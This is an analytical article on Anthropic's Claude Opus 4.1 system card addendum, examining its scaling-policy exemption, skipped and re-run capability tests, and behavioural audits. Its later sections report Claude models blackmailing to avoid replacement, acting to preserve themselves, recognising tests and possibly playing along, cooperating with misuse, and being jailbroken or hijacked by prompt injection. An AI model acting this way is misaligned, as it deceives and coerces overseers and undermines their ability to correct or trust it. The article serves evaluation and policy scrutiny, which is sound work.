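# Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 system card addendum and safety reporting for incremental AI releases

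## What the addendum is, and the rule that made its main tests optional

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, a large language model, on 5 August 2025 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, released 75 days earlier on 22 May. The release post, *Claude Opus 4.1*, presented it as better at coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. The price stayed the same, and Anthropic promised "substantially larger improvements" within weeks.

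AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which reports the model's safety tests, its behaviour and the reasons for releasing it. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic instead wrote a 22-page supplement, *System Card Addendum* (2025), to its May card for Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The May card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), runs to more than 120 pages. The addendum makes little sense without it, because it refers readers to that card for the threat models, the method and pass mark of each dangerous-capability test, and the reasoning behind the model's safeguards.

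Anthropic did not have to run those dangerous-capability tests on Opus 4.1. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk first published in September 2023, determined whether a new model needed them. The version in force when Opus 4.1 came out was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective from 14 May. Anthropic replaced the rule described here when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

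### Capability thresholds and the ASL-3 Standard

The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Version 2.2 has two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research. The lower weapons threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy such weapons. The higher one is the ability to substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The lower research threshold is the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one is the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress as a whole.

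Anthropic groups the matching safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, the baseline. The ASL-3 Standard adds protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes both. Separate AI classifiers guard against misuse by monitoring the model's inputs and outputs in real time and blocking a narrow class of weapons-related material, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to find ways around them. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect against theft. These include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which are so large that a thief would have to move a conspicuous amount of data.

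Anthropic has to show that a model is well short of a threshold, and if it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed it. Opus 4 was the first model to which it applied ASL-3, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 was past the lower weapons threshold, though it had not concluded that it was. It did rule out a need for ASL-4, and it called the new safeguards "precautionary" and "provisional". According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided to take steps towards the standard in anticipation of its next models, even though its most recent one at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it.

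Anthropic kept the ASL-3 Standard in place for Opus 4.1, again as a precaution, and pointed to the May card for the reasons. This left open whether Opus 4 had really crossed the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic had said that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 on this point and might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. Its tests of Opus 4.1 focused instead on confirming that the upgrade remained well below the ASL-4 thresholds.

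### The "notably more capable" rule

Section 3.1 of version 2.2 divides testing into two stages. Anthropic undertakes to carry out preliminary assessments "routinely", on new and existing models. A preliminary assessment has one purpose, which is to find out whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions is enough:

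- **Compute trigger.** The model does notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defines as a gain of 4x or more in effective compute.
- **Calendar trigger.** Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated, measured in calendar time.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, may also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Anthropic's summary of the rule in the addendum omits this third route. If neither condition holds and the officer does not order an assessment, "no further testing is necessary".

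Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the amount of extra training that would have produced it. Suppose *P(C)* is the score that the baseline model's recipe would reach with training compute *C*, and the baseline used *C₀*. A new model that scores *s* then has a gain of *K*, where *P(K × C₀) = s*. Better algorithms and bigger computers count the same way, since *K* depends only on the score. Finding *K* requires the curve *P*, which means fitting a trend across models of different sizes. It also requires tests on which scores still rise with scale, because the curve is flat once a test is saturated and *K* can't be determined from it.

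Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it planned to track the metric during pretraining, the long first phase of training on large bodies of text, over a weighted mix of datasets such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and added that it might replace the metric. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later gave a reason for this caution. It treats the gain from a better algorithm as a function of the compute at which the gain is measured. Some innovations help more at larger scale, so the same pair of training methods can yield different multipliers at different reference points, which a fixed 4x threshold does not account for.

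The calendar trigger exists because the compute metric leaves out most of what happens after pretraining. Anthropic had no measure for the effect of fine-tuning, better prompting or agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), so it counted months. A survey of such methods, linked in the policy, suggests that the omission matters. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converted published improvements into equivalent training compute and found that most were worth more than a 5x increase on the relevant benchmarks, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training run. These figures come from a review of published results, and each applies only to the tasks that the method helps with. Still, a single good technique could exceed 4x by this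 measure, while under the policy only the weeks that had passed would count.

A model that met either condition would have faced much more than a longer list of benchmarks. For a comprehensive assessment Anthropic had to do four things:

- map the likely ways in which people could misuse the model, and argue that it had missed no substantial one;
- run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that low scores did not come from faults in the tests;
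- try to draw out the model's full ability with the resources of a realistic attacker, on versions without the safety training that can hide a skill behind a refusal;
- forecast, informally, how far results might improve before the next round.

The findings then went into a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used to decide whether to deploy the model. If they chose to deploy, they had to share the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with an advisory role. Anthropic aimed to finish this process within about a month of a model qualifying as "notably more capable". It had followed the process for Opus 4, and a second internal team had criticised the first team's report.

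### Why the baseline matters

A rule that exempts small improvements could let a developer make a large advance through a series of exempt releases. Version 2.2 guards against this by having Anthropic compare each model with the last one it assessed comprehensively, not with its immediate predecessor. The table shows a hypothetical series in which each release is a 1.5x gain over the one before and comes 75 days later, the same interval as between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

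| Release after the full assessment | Day | Gain on its predecessor | Gain on the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 150 | 1.5x | 2.3x |
| 3 | 225 | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 4 | 300 | 1.5x | 5.1x |

On compute alone, the fourth release triggers a comprehensive assessment. If each release were compared only with its predecessor, none would ever trigger one. At this spacing, the six-month limit would require an assessment sooner, between the second and third releases. The compute trigger would come first only if Anthropic shipped four such upgrades in six months, roughly one every six weeks.

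The rule does allow a gain of just under 4x over just under six months without a full assessment. Raters in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objected to a similar feature in another developer's policy. They argued that how often a company tests should not depend on its noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be larger than the company's safeguards can handle.

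### Did Opus 4.1 fall below the line?

Anthropic states in the addendum that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4, which is the correct baseline because it had just had a comprehensive assessment. The six-month condition was clearly not met, since Opus 4.1 launched 75 days after Opus 4. The interval would still be well under six months if counted from some weeks before the May launch, when Anthropic was still testing Opus 4.

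On the compute half of the rule, Anthropic gives no effective-compute figure for Opus 4.1, doesn't estimate how far below 4x it was, and doesn't say which tests or weights it used. It is also unclear how the metric would apply. The footnote defines a gain in terms of a pretrained model, but the addendum doesn't explain whether Opus 4.1 involved any new pretraining. If it was the same base model with more fine-tuning, the compute trigger hardly applies and only the time trigger mattered. If the gain is measured by the finished model's test scores, Anthropic had to run automated tests to apply the rule, so it is a little odd to describe that testing as voluntary. Anthropic does call the results "consistent with" a model below the threshold, and the score changes it reports are mostly small, but it doesn't convert them into a multiple of compute.

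None of this makes the conclusion likely to be wrong. The best evidence against it comes from a customer, the coding company Windsurf, whose report Anthropic publicized. Windsurf found a gain of one standard deviation on its benchmark of junior-developer tasks, about the same as the gain from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4, which had gone through full testing. One firm's private benchmark is weak evidence, and these tasks have little to do with weapons work. But coding is one of the two domains Anthropic names as examples of what effective compute should track.

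An earlier release gives more reason to doubt that the 4x threshold was sensitive. In 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reported that the new model solved 64% of problems on an internal agentic coding test, while Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's strongest model, solved 38%. Anthropic still judged that the new model did not reach the threshold, and there too it published no figure to support this. It ran safety tests anyway, as it later did for Opus 4.1, citing its voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul AI summit, and how much it still had to learn about evaluation.

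In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, written in the week of the release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, argued that there has to be some cutoff for full testing, since nobody wants a hypothetical version 4.0.1 to need it. He would have put "extremely low odds" on a small upgrade crossing another important threshold so soon after the move to ASL-3. But the criteria seemed to him "a little loose" now that he could see them in use, and he guessed that Anthropic agreed, since it had tested the model anyway. His guess seems fair, because a company fully confident in its exemption would have had less reason to test.

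### From three months to six

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to evaluate its models after every 4x jump in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to keep up with fine-tuning and tools. Version 2.0 doubled the three-month interval to six in October 2024. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the shorter cycle had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it also disclosed that it had recently finished one set of evaluations three days late. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) presents the longer interval as a way to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

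The change may have mattered for Opus 4.1. If Anthropic finished evaluating Opus 4 before 5 May, three months before Opus 4.1 came out, the old timetable would have required another round of evaluations by the release.

Critics noticed the loosening at once. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from October 2024, called the new wording weaker than the old and objected to the word "routinely". Anthropic had promised to check routinely whether six months had passed, instead of promising a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The post called six months "fine for now", but argued that as models became more dangerous and progress faster, an evaluation from some time in the past six months would be a poor substitute for testing the final model before release, even if such testing delays releases and tempts companies to rush the tests.

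An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the complaint contradicted itself, because the policy in effect already required an assessment at least every six months. The author answered that if "routinely" meant every two months, Anthropic could check at 5.5 months, find that six months had not yet passed, and check again only at 7.5 months, leaving more than six months without a full assessment. Another commenter had read the new rule as setting when evaluations start but not when they end, which would also lengthen the gap. The author did not suspect Anthropic of planning to exploit any of this, and mainly objected that outsiders comparing companies could not write down a clear commitment. The author was right about the wording, and "routinely" was still in version 2.2.

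### Testing and publishing are separate duties

Mowshowitz also wrote that "the whole system card and RSP testing process was optional". This follows from section 3.1 for the testing, but it is less clear that the card was optional, because section 3.1 concerns only assessment, and Anthropic claims in the addendum only that new RSP evaluations were not required.

Elsewhere in version 2.2, the body of the policy lists publishing model cards, an older name for system cards, among the measures of the ASL-2 Deployment Standard, Anthropic's baseline for every model. Appendix B, which sets out that standard in full, calls more narrowly for model cards "for significant new models", describing the models' capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. Anthropic does not define "significant". It described Opus 4.1 as an updated version of an existing model, which suggests it could have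 argued that no card was required. But Opus 4.1 could plausibly count as a significant new model, because it had its own name and version number and Anthropic urged all Opus 4 users to adopt it.

Section 7.2 contains a broader commitment by Anthropic to release "key information" about the evaluation and deployment of its models, including summaries of Capability Reports when it deploys a model. A Capability Report follows a comprehensive assessment, which the policy did not require for Opus 4.1, so there did not have to be a new report to summarise. The commitment to release key information still applied, but the policy did not specify how much was enough. Version 2.2 therefore probably required some public document, but Anthropic could choose its length and which tests to include.

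## How the dangerous-capability tests were re-run

Anthropic re-ran part of its May test programme on Opus 4.1, although its policy did not require this. It used only automated tests, which need no human participants and produce scores quickly, mainly to rule out ASL-4. It gave low priority to saturated tests and compared the new scores with those of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to support its description of the upgrade as incremental.

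Most of these are rule-out evaluations. Anthropic picks a task that a model with the dangerous ability should manage and sets a cutoff score. A model that scores below the cutoff presumably lacks the ability, while a higher score calls for closer study. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold requires a rule-in evaluation, which Anthropic described in May as much harder to run because it typically involves trials with people. The August tests included no such trials, so a high score could raise a concern but hardly confirm it.

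In May, Anthropic had declared two tests saturated because its models had already passed the bar. These were a set of virology questions with images and a data-cleaning task from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Neither could still show that a model lacked a dangerous capability, so there was little reason to repeat them. But Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.1 "remained below critical thresholds in all non-saturated evals" of autonomy is partly true by construction, since the company had set aside the data-cleaning task, which Opus 4 passed.

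### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic skipped five kinds of testing that it had used for Opus 4.

| Skipped for Opus 4.1 | What it involved in May | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trial | Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without Claude | Average score of 63% with Opus 4, 25% without |
| Expert red-teaming | Biosecurity specialists probed the model for dangerous help over two or three days | More risk in parts of the weapons pathway, but little help to experts |
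| Internal AI research suite 2 | The model attempted scaled-down versions of Anthropic research projects | 0.355, against a bar of 0.6 |
| Survey of internal users | Staff tried the model on their own research for over two hours | None of four thought it could replace a junior researcher |
| Government testing | US and UK AI institutes ran independent assessments | No results in the May card |

The uplift trial had come closest to a limit. Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53, about a tenth below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered the acceptable maximum. Anthropic had already responded to that narrow margin by applying ASL-3. The loss of the expert red-teaming probably mattered more for the ASL-4 decision, because the red-teaming directly tested whether the model could help a specialist design new weapons.

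The lack of government testing also meant that the addendum's section on CBRN weapons has new results only for biology. Anthropic runs no tests of its own for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks and relies on partners, including the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency.

The addendum also doesn't describe Anthropic's elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, or mention a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.1, meaning one without safety training. For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required elicitation on such versions. In May, Anthropic had tested several helpful-only versions of Opus 4 and included their scores in the Capability Report.

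### Biology

Two of the biology tests bear on the ASL-4 threshold, which concerns help to a state weapons programme. The first consists of six computational tasks in analysing and engineering pathogens. Outside partners helped set a lower bound for each task, below which a model clearly cannot do it. Anthropic found minor improvements on two tasks, and scores on four fell below the lower bound, as they had for Opus 4. The other two tasks are less reassuring. On one of them, half of the Claude 4 models' outputs in May had scored above the lower bound. Some of those high scores may overstate the models' skill, because Anthropic found that models could sometimes look up or recall an answer instead of working it out.

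The second test, creative biology, consists of questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways. Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 ± 0.09 and Opus 4 0.47 ± 0.09. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expects human experts to score about 0.10. The test has no clear pass mark, so Anthropic treats a score similar to those of earlier models as weak evidence of safety. In May it warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes make it hard to notice when a threshold is crossed. The comparison model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in May, which scored 0.41, to Opus 4 in August.

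The remaining biology tests concern the lower, ASL-3 threshold, and their results changed little, some up and some down. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, Opus 4.1 scored one or two points out of a hundred higher than Opus 4 on three parts and two points lower on the fourth. It performed about as well as Opus 4 at designing DNA fragments that evade the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. On two longer virology tasks, it scored 0.86 (up from 0.84) and 0.67 (down from 0.72). Anthropic treats a score below 0.5 as ruling out ASL-3 ability and a score above 0.8 as a sign of it, so the first result supports keeping the ASL-3 safeguards.

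### AI research and software engineering

Anthropic's first internal research suite tests a model's ability to improve machine-learning code. The company published a second set of scores for both models in its September *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

| Task and measure | Opus 4, August | Opus 4.1, August | Opus 4, September | Opus 4.1, September | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimisation (best speed-up of low-level code) | 72.65x | 58.47x | 48.92x | 66.86x | up to 100x |
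| Text-based reinforcement learning (best score) | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.675 | 0.475 | 0.9 |
| Training optimisation (average best speed-up) | 2.993x | 2.837x | 2.8x | 2.5x | 4x |
| Four-legged robot simulation (best score, easier variant) | 1.25 | 1.183 | 0.769 | 1.005 | 1 |
| Compiler for a new language (basic tests passed) | 64.4% | 74.4% | – | 75.6% | 90% |
| Compiler for a new language (advanced tests passed) | 9.4% | 6.8% | – | 8.3% | 90% |

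Opus 4.1 also had a slightly larger error than Opus 4 on time series forecasting. Anthropic summarised the results by saying that Opus 4.1 scored "slightly lower" than Opus 4 "in a few cases", but in Anthropic's own August figures, Opus 4.1 did worse on five of the six tasks and on the harder half of the sixth.

The clearest gain came on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects for which the model must write working fixes. Anthropic used 42 problems that should each take a person more than an hour. It set the bar at solving half of them, or 21, to mark an early checkpoint on the way to the AI research thresholds. That checkpoint is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

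The average rose from 16.6 problems to 18.4. Opus 4 had been 4.4 problems short of the threshold, so the gain of 1.8 covered about two-fifths of the remaining distance. Two more gains of the same size would take the average past the threshold. Some of the gain might be due to chance. If Anthropic averaged ten runs for each model, as its method specifies, variation between runs could produce a typical difference of up to about 1.4 problems between two equally good models.

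A score below this bar also turned out not to show clearly that a model was short of the checkpoint. In September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.3% of a slightly larger set, still under half, yet Anthropic wrote that its models were by then "arguably" at the checkpoint.

The skipped second research suite showed a larger change. Opus 4.1 scored 0.507 on it in September, up from Opus 4's 0.355 in May, which closed about three-fifths of the gap to the bar of 0.6. Part of the rise probably came from a better set-up. Anthropic had suspected in May that its prompts, tuned for Sonnet 3.7, were lowering the newer models' scores, and Sonnet 4's score also rose between the two rounds, from 0.365 to 0.403. Opus 4.1 stayed below the bar, but readers of the August addendum could not have known how close it was.

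### Cyber

The policy sets no formal threshold for cyber abilities and requires only ongoing assessment. Anthropic reports only one cyber score, from Cybench, a public set of security puzzles in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 and Opus 4 solved 16. In May, Anthropic had said that its key indicator of catastrophic risk was a different kind of test, in which a model carries out attacks across networks of machines, but the addendum includes no results for those tests.

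A gap of two puzzles in 35 is too small to distinguish improvement from chance. Only puzzles that one model solved and the other failed help show which is better, and if the models are equally good, each of those is as likely to have been solved by Opus 4.1 as by Opus 4. The most favourable case for Opus 4.1 is that it solved everything Opus 4 did and two more. Even then, it would get both of those puzzles by chance one time in four. If it solved four that Opus 4 failed but failed two that Opus 4 solved, chance would produce a result at least that good about one time in three. To bring that probability below 5%, Opus 4.1 would have needed to solve at least five puzzles that Opus 4 failed and fail none that Opus 4 solved.

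The scoring adds noise because a puzzle counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. A puzzle that a model solves on 2% of attempts has a 45% chance of counting (1 − 0.98³⁰), so the same model could gain or lose a few puzzles on a repeat run. The scoring can also hide progress, because a model that solves a puzzle on 10% of attempts already has a 96% chance of credit for it. Its score would barely change if it improved to 50%.

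### What a lower or unchanged score can mean

The two sets of kernel results show how unstable a "best run" score is. Opus 4's best speed-up fell by a third between the rounds, more than the August gap between the two models. The models also swapped places between rounds, both here and on the robot task. A best score depends on one lucky run and tends to rise with the number of runs, so a lower one is poor evidence that a model has become worse. Anthropic didn't explain the changes and may have altered the set-up. Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 in both rounds on text-based reinforcement learning and training optimisation, so it may really be weaker at those tasks.

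Weak elicitation also lowered at least one score. In August, Anthropic described the drop from Opus 4's 0.72 to Opus 4.1's 0.67 on the second virology task as slightly poorer performance. In September, it attributed the drop to not having used a helpful-only model to test Opus 4.1. Opus 4's score was the best from several versions of the model, so the comparison was uneven and made Opus 4.1 look safer.

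Anthropic gave most weight to its finding that Opus 4.1 showed no significant differences on the ASL-4 rule-out tests. An imprecise test can easily miss a real difference. If the ±0.09 margins on the creative biology test are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.12 to a gain of about 0.14. The change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 was only 0.04, so the test could have missed an improvement three times that size.

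Anthropic would have stronger evidence of an upper limit if it showed that skilled people with an attacker's resources had tried to get more out of the model and still fallen short of the bar. It came nearer to this with Opus 4. For Opus 4.1, it argued mostly that the model must be below the thresholds because Opus 4 was and the two score about the same. That is reasonable where the margin is wide, as with the advanced compiler tests, but less so on SWE-bench, where Opus 4.1 was 2.6 problems from the bar. Mowshowitz thought most of the differences looked like measurement error and random fluctuation, and considered it "very clear" that Opus 4.1 did not need ASL-4. The scores support that conclusion for August, but margins could disappear quickly. In September, Sonnet 4.5 reached a 5.5x speed-up on training optimisation, well past the 4x bar.

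### Outside measurements of the upgrade

The headline gain Anthropic reported for the upgrade was also small. Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on the full SWE-bench Verified set, up from 72.5% for Opus 4. Kellogg (2025), who noted these scores in a thread, called the model incremental and repeated talk of a slight regression. Windsurf, however, had likened the gain to the step from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.

METR's measurements agree with Windsurf's comparison surprisingly well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists these estimates from the original set of tasks:

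| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 28–94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 minutes | 38–132 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 44–144 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 minutes | 56–215 |

Each upgrade lengthened the horizon by about a third. The intervals overlap heavily, but the gap between two models is less uncertain than the overlap suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and both models were tested on the same ones. The choice of tasks still matters, since Opus 4's horizon rose to 101 minutes when METR re-estimated it on a larger set. METR did not re-estimate Opus 4.1. METR (2026) has cautioned that many people overstate the precision of these figures. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a later correction to the statistical model cut recent models' horizons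 by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

Taken at face value, a gain of a third in 75 days is roughly the normal pace of the field, so it is fair to call one such step "incremental". On METR's original tasks, the doubling time for leading models since 2023 was 165 days, which implies 37% growth over 75 days. The faster trend since 2024 implies about 60%.

The gain may have been limited to coding and similar work. Mowshowitz collected early reactions, in which one tester saw no improvement on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Another found the same average on a web research test, with better results on numerical tasks and worse ones on qualitative reasoning. Users of Anthropic's coding tool disagreed, with some calling the model much better and one noticing no difference. Anthropic had also changed the instructions given to Claude in its chat app at about the same time, which makes users'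 impressions harder to interpret. Mowshowitz concluded that the upgrade probably helped coding agents more than the benchmarks indicated and did little for anything far from coding. That would fit the nearly flat biology scores, and it means the skipped tests mattered most for AI research.

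## How the model's behaviour was compared with that of Opus 4

Anthropic's rule for dangerous-capability testing concerns what a model can do, so it didn't cover the checks on behaviour. For these, Anthropic ran a shortened version of its May programme, looking mainly for large, unexpected changes. It didn't expect many, because it had built Opus 4.1 in a way that should preserve most of Opus 4's behavioural traits.

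### Refusals, bias and misuse of agents

The simplest test uses single requests that clearly break Anthropic's usage policy, such as a question about how to write ransomware. Anthropic also sends harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a question about how to store ammunition safely at home, to check that the model doesn't refuse too often.

| Measure | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to violating requests | 97.27% (± 0.43) | 98.76% (± 0.29) |
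| Refusals of benign requests | 0.05% (± 0.07) | 0.08% (± 0.09) |
| Stereotype bias when the answer is clear (0 is best) | −0.60% | −0.51% |
| Stereotype bias when the answer is unclear (0 is best) | 0.21% | 0.20% |

Harmful replies fell from 2.73% of violating requests to 1.24%, a drop nearly three times the combined margin of error. Refusals of benign requests rose from 0.05% to 0.08%, or three more per 10,000, but the combined margin of error is almost four times that rise. The figures therefore don't establish Mowshowitz's claim that the drop in harmful replies came at the expense of more refusals of benign requests. He welcomed the drop, and the refusals didn't trouble him much, since he had met only one in his own use.

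Anthropic measured the improvement in August using only English requests, so the results don't show how Opus 4.1 handles harmful requests in other languages. The May tests covered several languages, and Anthropic had since added policy areas and replaced some prompts. Opus 4 scored 98.43% on the May version, according to Anthropic, so its score fell by 1.16 points because of the change of test alone, nearly as much as the gap between the two models.

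Anthropic also reported no new results from its harder general tests. These tests, which it had reported in May, covered ambiguous requests, long conversations and StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which an attacker model tries known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). When Opus 4 ran without extended thinking (lengthy reasoning before it answers), at least one jailbreak worked on 18.21% of the StrongREJECT prompts. The harder tests had more room to show a difference than the single-request tests, which Anthropic was describing as "becoming saturated" by September. By then, Sonnet 4 had also failed 20–40% of the time in several risk areas on a new set of long conversations. Mowshowitz noted that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, got past Opus 4.1's safeguards immediately.

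The bias scores come from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about age, disability, gender and similar traits. The differences between the two models' scores were all within the margin of error. For child safety and political bias, Anthropic wrote only that the models performed similarly.

The addendum gave no figures for agentic safety either. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.1 would carry out harmful tasks on a computer, whether it would write malicious code, and whether hidden text on a screen could hijack it (prompt injection). Each test gave results similar to those of Opus 4. According to the May figures, Opus 4 resisted 71% of about 600 prompt injection scenarios unaided and 89% with Anthropic's safeguards. If Opus 4.1 was much the same, about one attack in nine still succeeded with the safeguards on. Readers can't tell how large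 a difference Anthropic would still have called similar.

### The automated behavioural audit

Tests of single requests can't show what a model does over a long task with tools and a persistent user. For that, Anthropic relied on an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model stages simulated conversations with another and a model scores the results. It worked as follows:

1. Anthropic drew up 290 seed instructions, each describing a scenario. In some, a user seeks help with acquiring nuclear weapons. In others, the model gets a chance to modify its own safeguards.
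2. An auditor agent built on Opus 4 acted out the scenarios. As Anthropic had explained in May, an auditor of this type can write the target model's standing instructions, invent tools and their outputs, start the target's reply for it, and rewind a conversation to try another approach.
3. The auditor produced 1,160 transcripts each with Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, or four per instruction on average. They ran from 24 to 64 turns.
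4. A model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on eight criteria.
5. Anthropic compared the average scores of the three models.

Two of the criteria cover cooperation with human misuse, and one of these includes only brazen cases, where the user needs no innocent pretext or repeated attempts. The others cover deception of the user, unexpected initiative, actions motivated only by self-preservation, whistleblowing on extreme wrongdoing when no other options remain, signs that the model suspects a test, and concerning behaviour of any kind.

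Anthropic found the clearest difference in cooperation with egregious misuse, which fell by about 25% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. In one example of such misuse from May, an early version of Opus 4 was told to act as a dark-web shopping assistant and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material.

The fall of about 25% with Opus 4.1 is in the number of transcripts that scored above 5 for cooperation, not in the average score. A transcript that drops from 6 to 5 counts as much as one that drops from 10 to 1. Anthropic didn't publish the counts, and a fall from 40 transcripts to 30 could easily be chance, while a fall from 400 to 300 almost certainly could not. Opus 4.1 also did better on the refusal tests, so some real improvement is likely. But it did not solve the problem, since Anthropic wrote in September that misuse through harmful standing instructions had been an issue with past models, "especially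 Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1".

The two models looked similar on the other criteria. Opus 4.1 still showed whistleblowing and self-preservation in the most extreme scenarios. Anthropic's staff read a selection of transcripts and saw no clearly new type of behaviour in Opus 4.1.

They also judged that sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with users, was about as common as before, though none of the eight criteria measures it. But Mowshowitz quoted two users who found the new model more willing to push back, and he expected a substantial improvement. He attributed part of it to the new chat-app instructions, which the audit would not have captured.

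As Anthropic acknowledged, the audit scores have little meaning on their own because they depend on the mix of scenarios. For example, a model can report its employer's fraud only if the auditor includes a fraud in the scenario. The comparison between models is more reliable because the audit used the same instructions for all three, but it doesn't show how often either Opus model misbehaves in ordinary use.

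Another weakness is that the auditor is closely related to the models it tested. If an Opus 4 auditor misses a fault that both Opus models share, the comparison is still fair, although both models look better than they should. A new fault in Opus 4.1 is more worrying, because an auditor built on the older model may not probe for it or recognise it. The audit is therefore better at measuring changes in known behaviour than at finding new problems. In May, Anthropic used several models as auditors to avoid such blind spots, though its published scores came from only one of them.

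### Blackmail and awareness of being tested

Anthropic also repeated a test in which the model works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced. The test is designed so that blackmail is the model's only way to stay in operation. In the version Anthropic described in May, the model read emails suggesting that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails indicated that its successor shared its values.

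In August, Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and said that both blackmail at "concerningly high rates", as do nearly all the models it has tested from any developer. It ran the test on versions still in training that were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released models. It therefore did not measure the blackmail rate of the model it released, though this probably made little difference to the result.

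A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the results less reliable. Anthropic saw what appeared to be a slight increase in this suspicion in Opus 4.1, up to the low level seen in Sonnet 4 and only in scenarios with cues that a person would also notice. In May, a classifier had flagged possible signs of it in 5 of 414 transcripts for Opus 4 and 18 for Sonnet 4, so a rise to Sonnet 4's level could be large compared with Opus 4's.

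Outside testers later found very different rates at which Opus 4.1 mentioned being tested. In findings that Anthropic published in September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Opus 4.1 did so in 1.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 22% of cases. The rate evidently depends heavily on the scenario. These figures also cover only what a model writes down, and Anthropic conceded that earlier models may have recognised Anthropic's tests as fictional and "played along".

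The institute also compared how often models act to preserve their current state when they learn they will be replaced. Opus 4.1 did so 3.3 times as often as an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4 did so 1.9 times as often as that early version. Opus 4.1 therefore did so about 1.7 times as often as Sonnet 4.

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) later judged the risk that Opus 4 might, on its own initiative, contribute to a future catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". It extended that conclusion to Opus 4.1 because of the model's similarity to Opus 4, but did not extend it to Sonnet 4.5.

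### Model welfare

In May, Anthropic had published its first assessment of whether Opus 4 might have experiences that matter morally. The assessment included experiments on which tasks the model prefers, conversations between two copies of it, a search of 250,000 real conversations for signs of distress or joy, and interviews by an outside group, Eleos AI Research.

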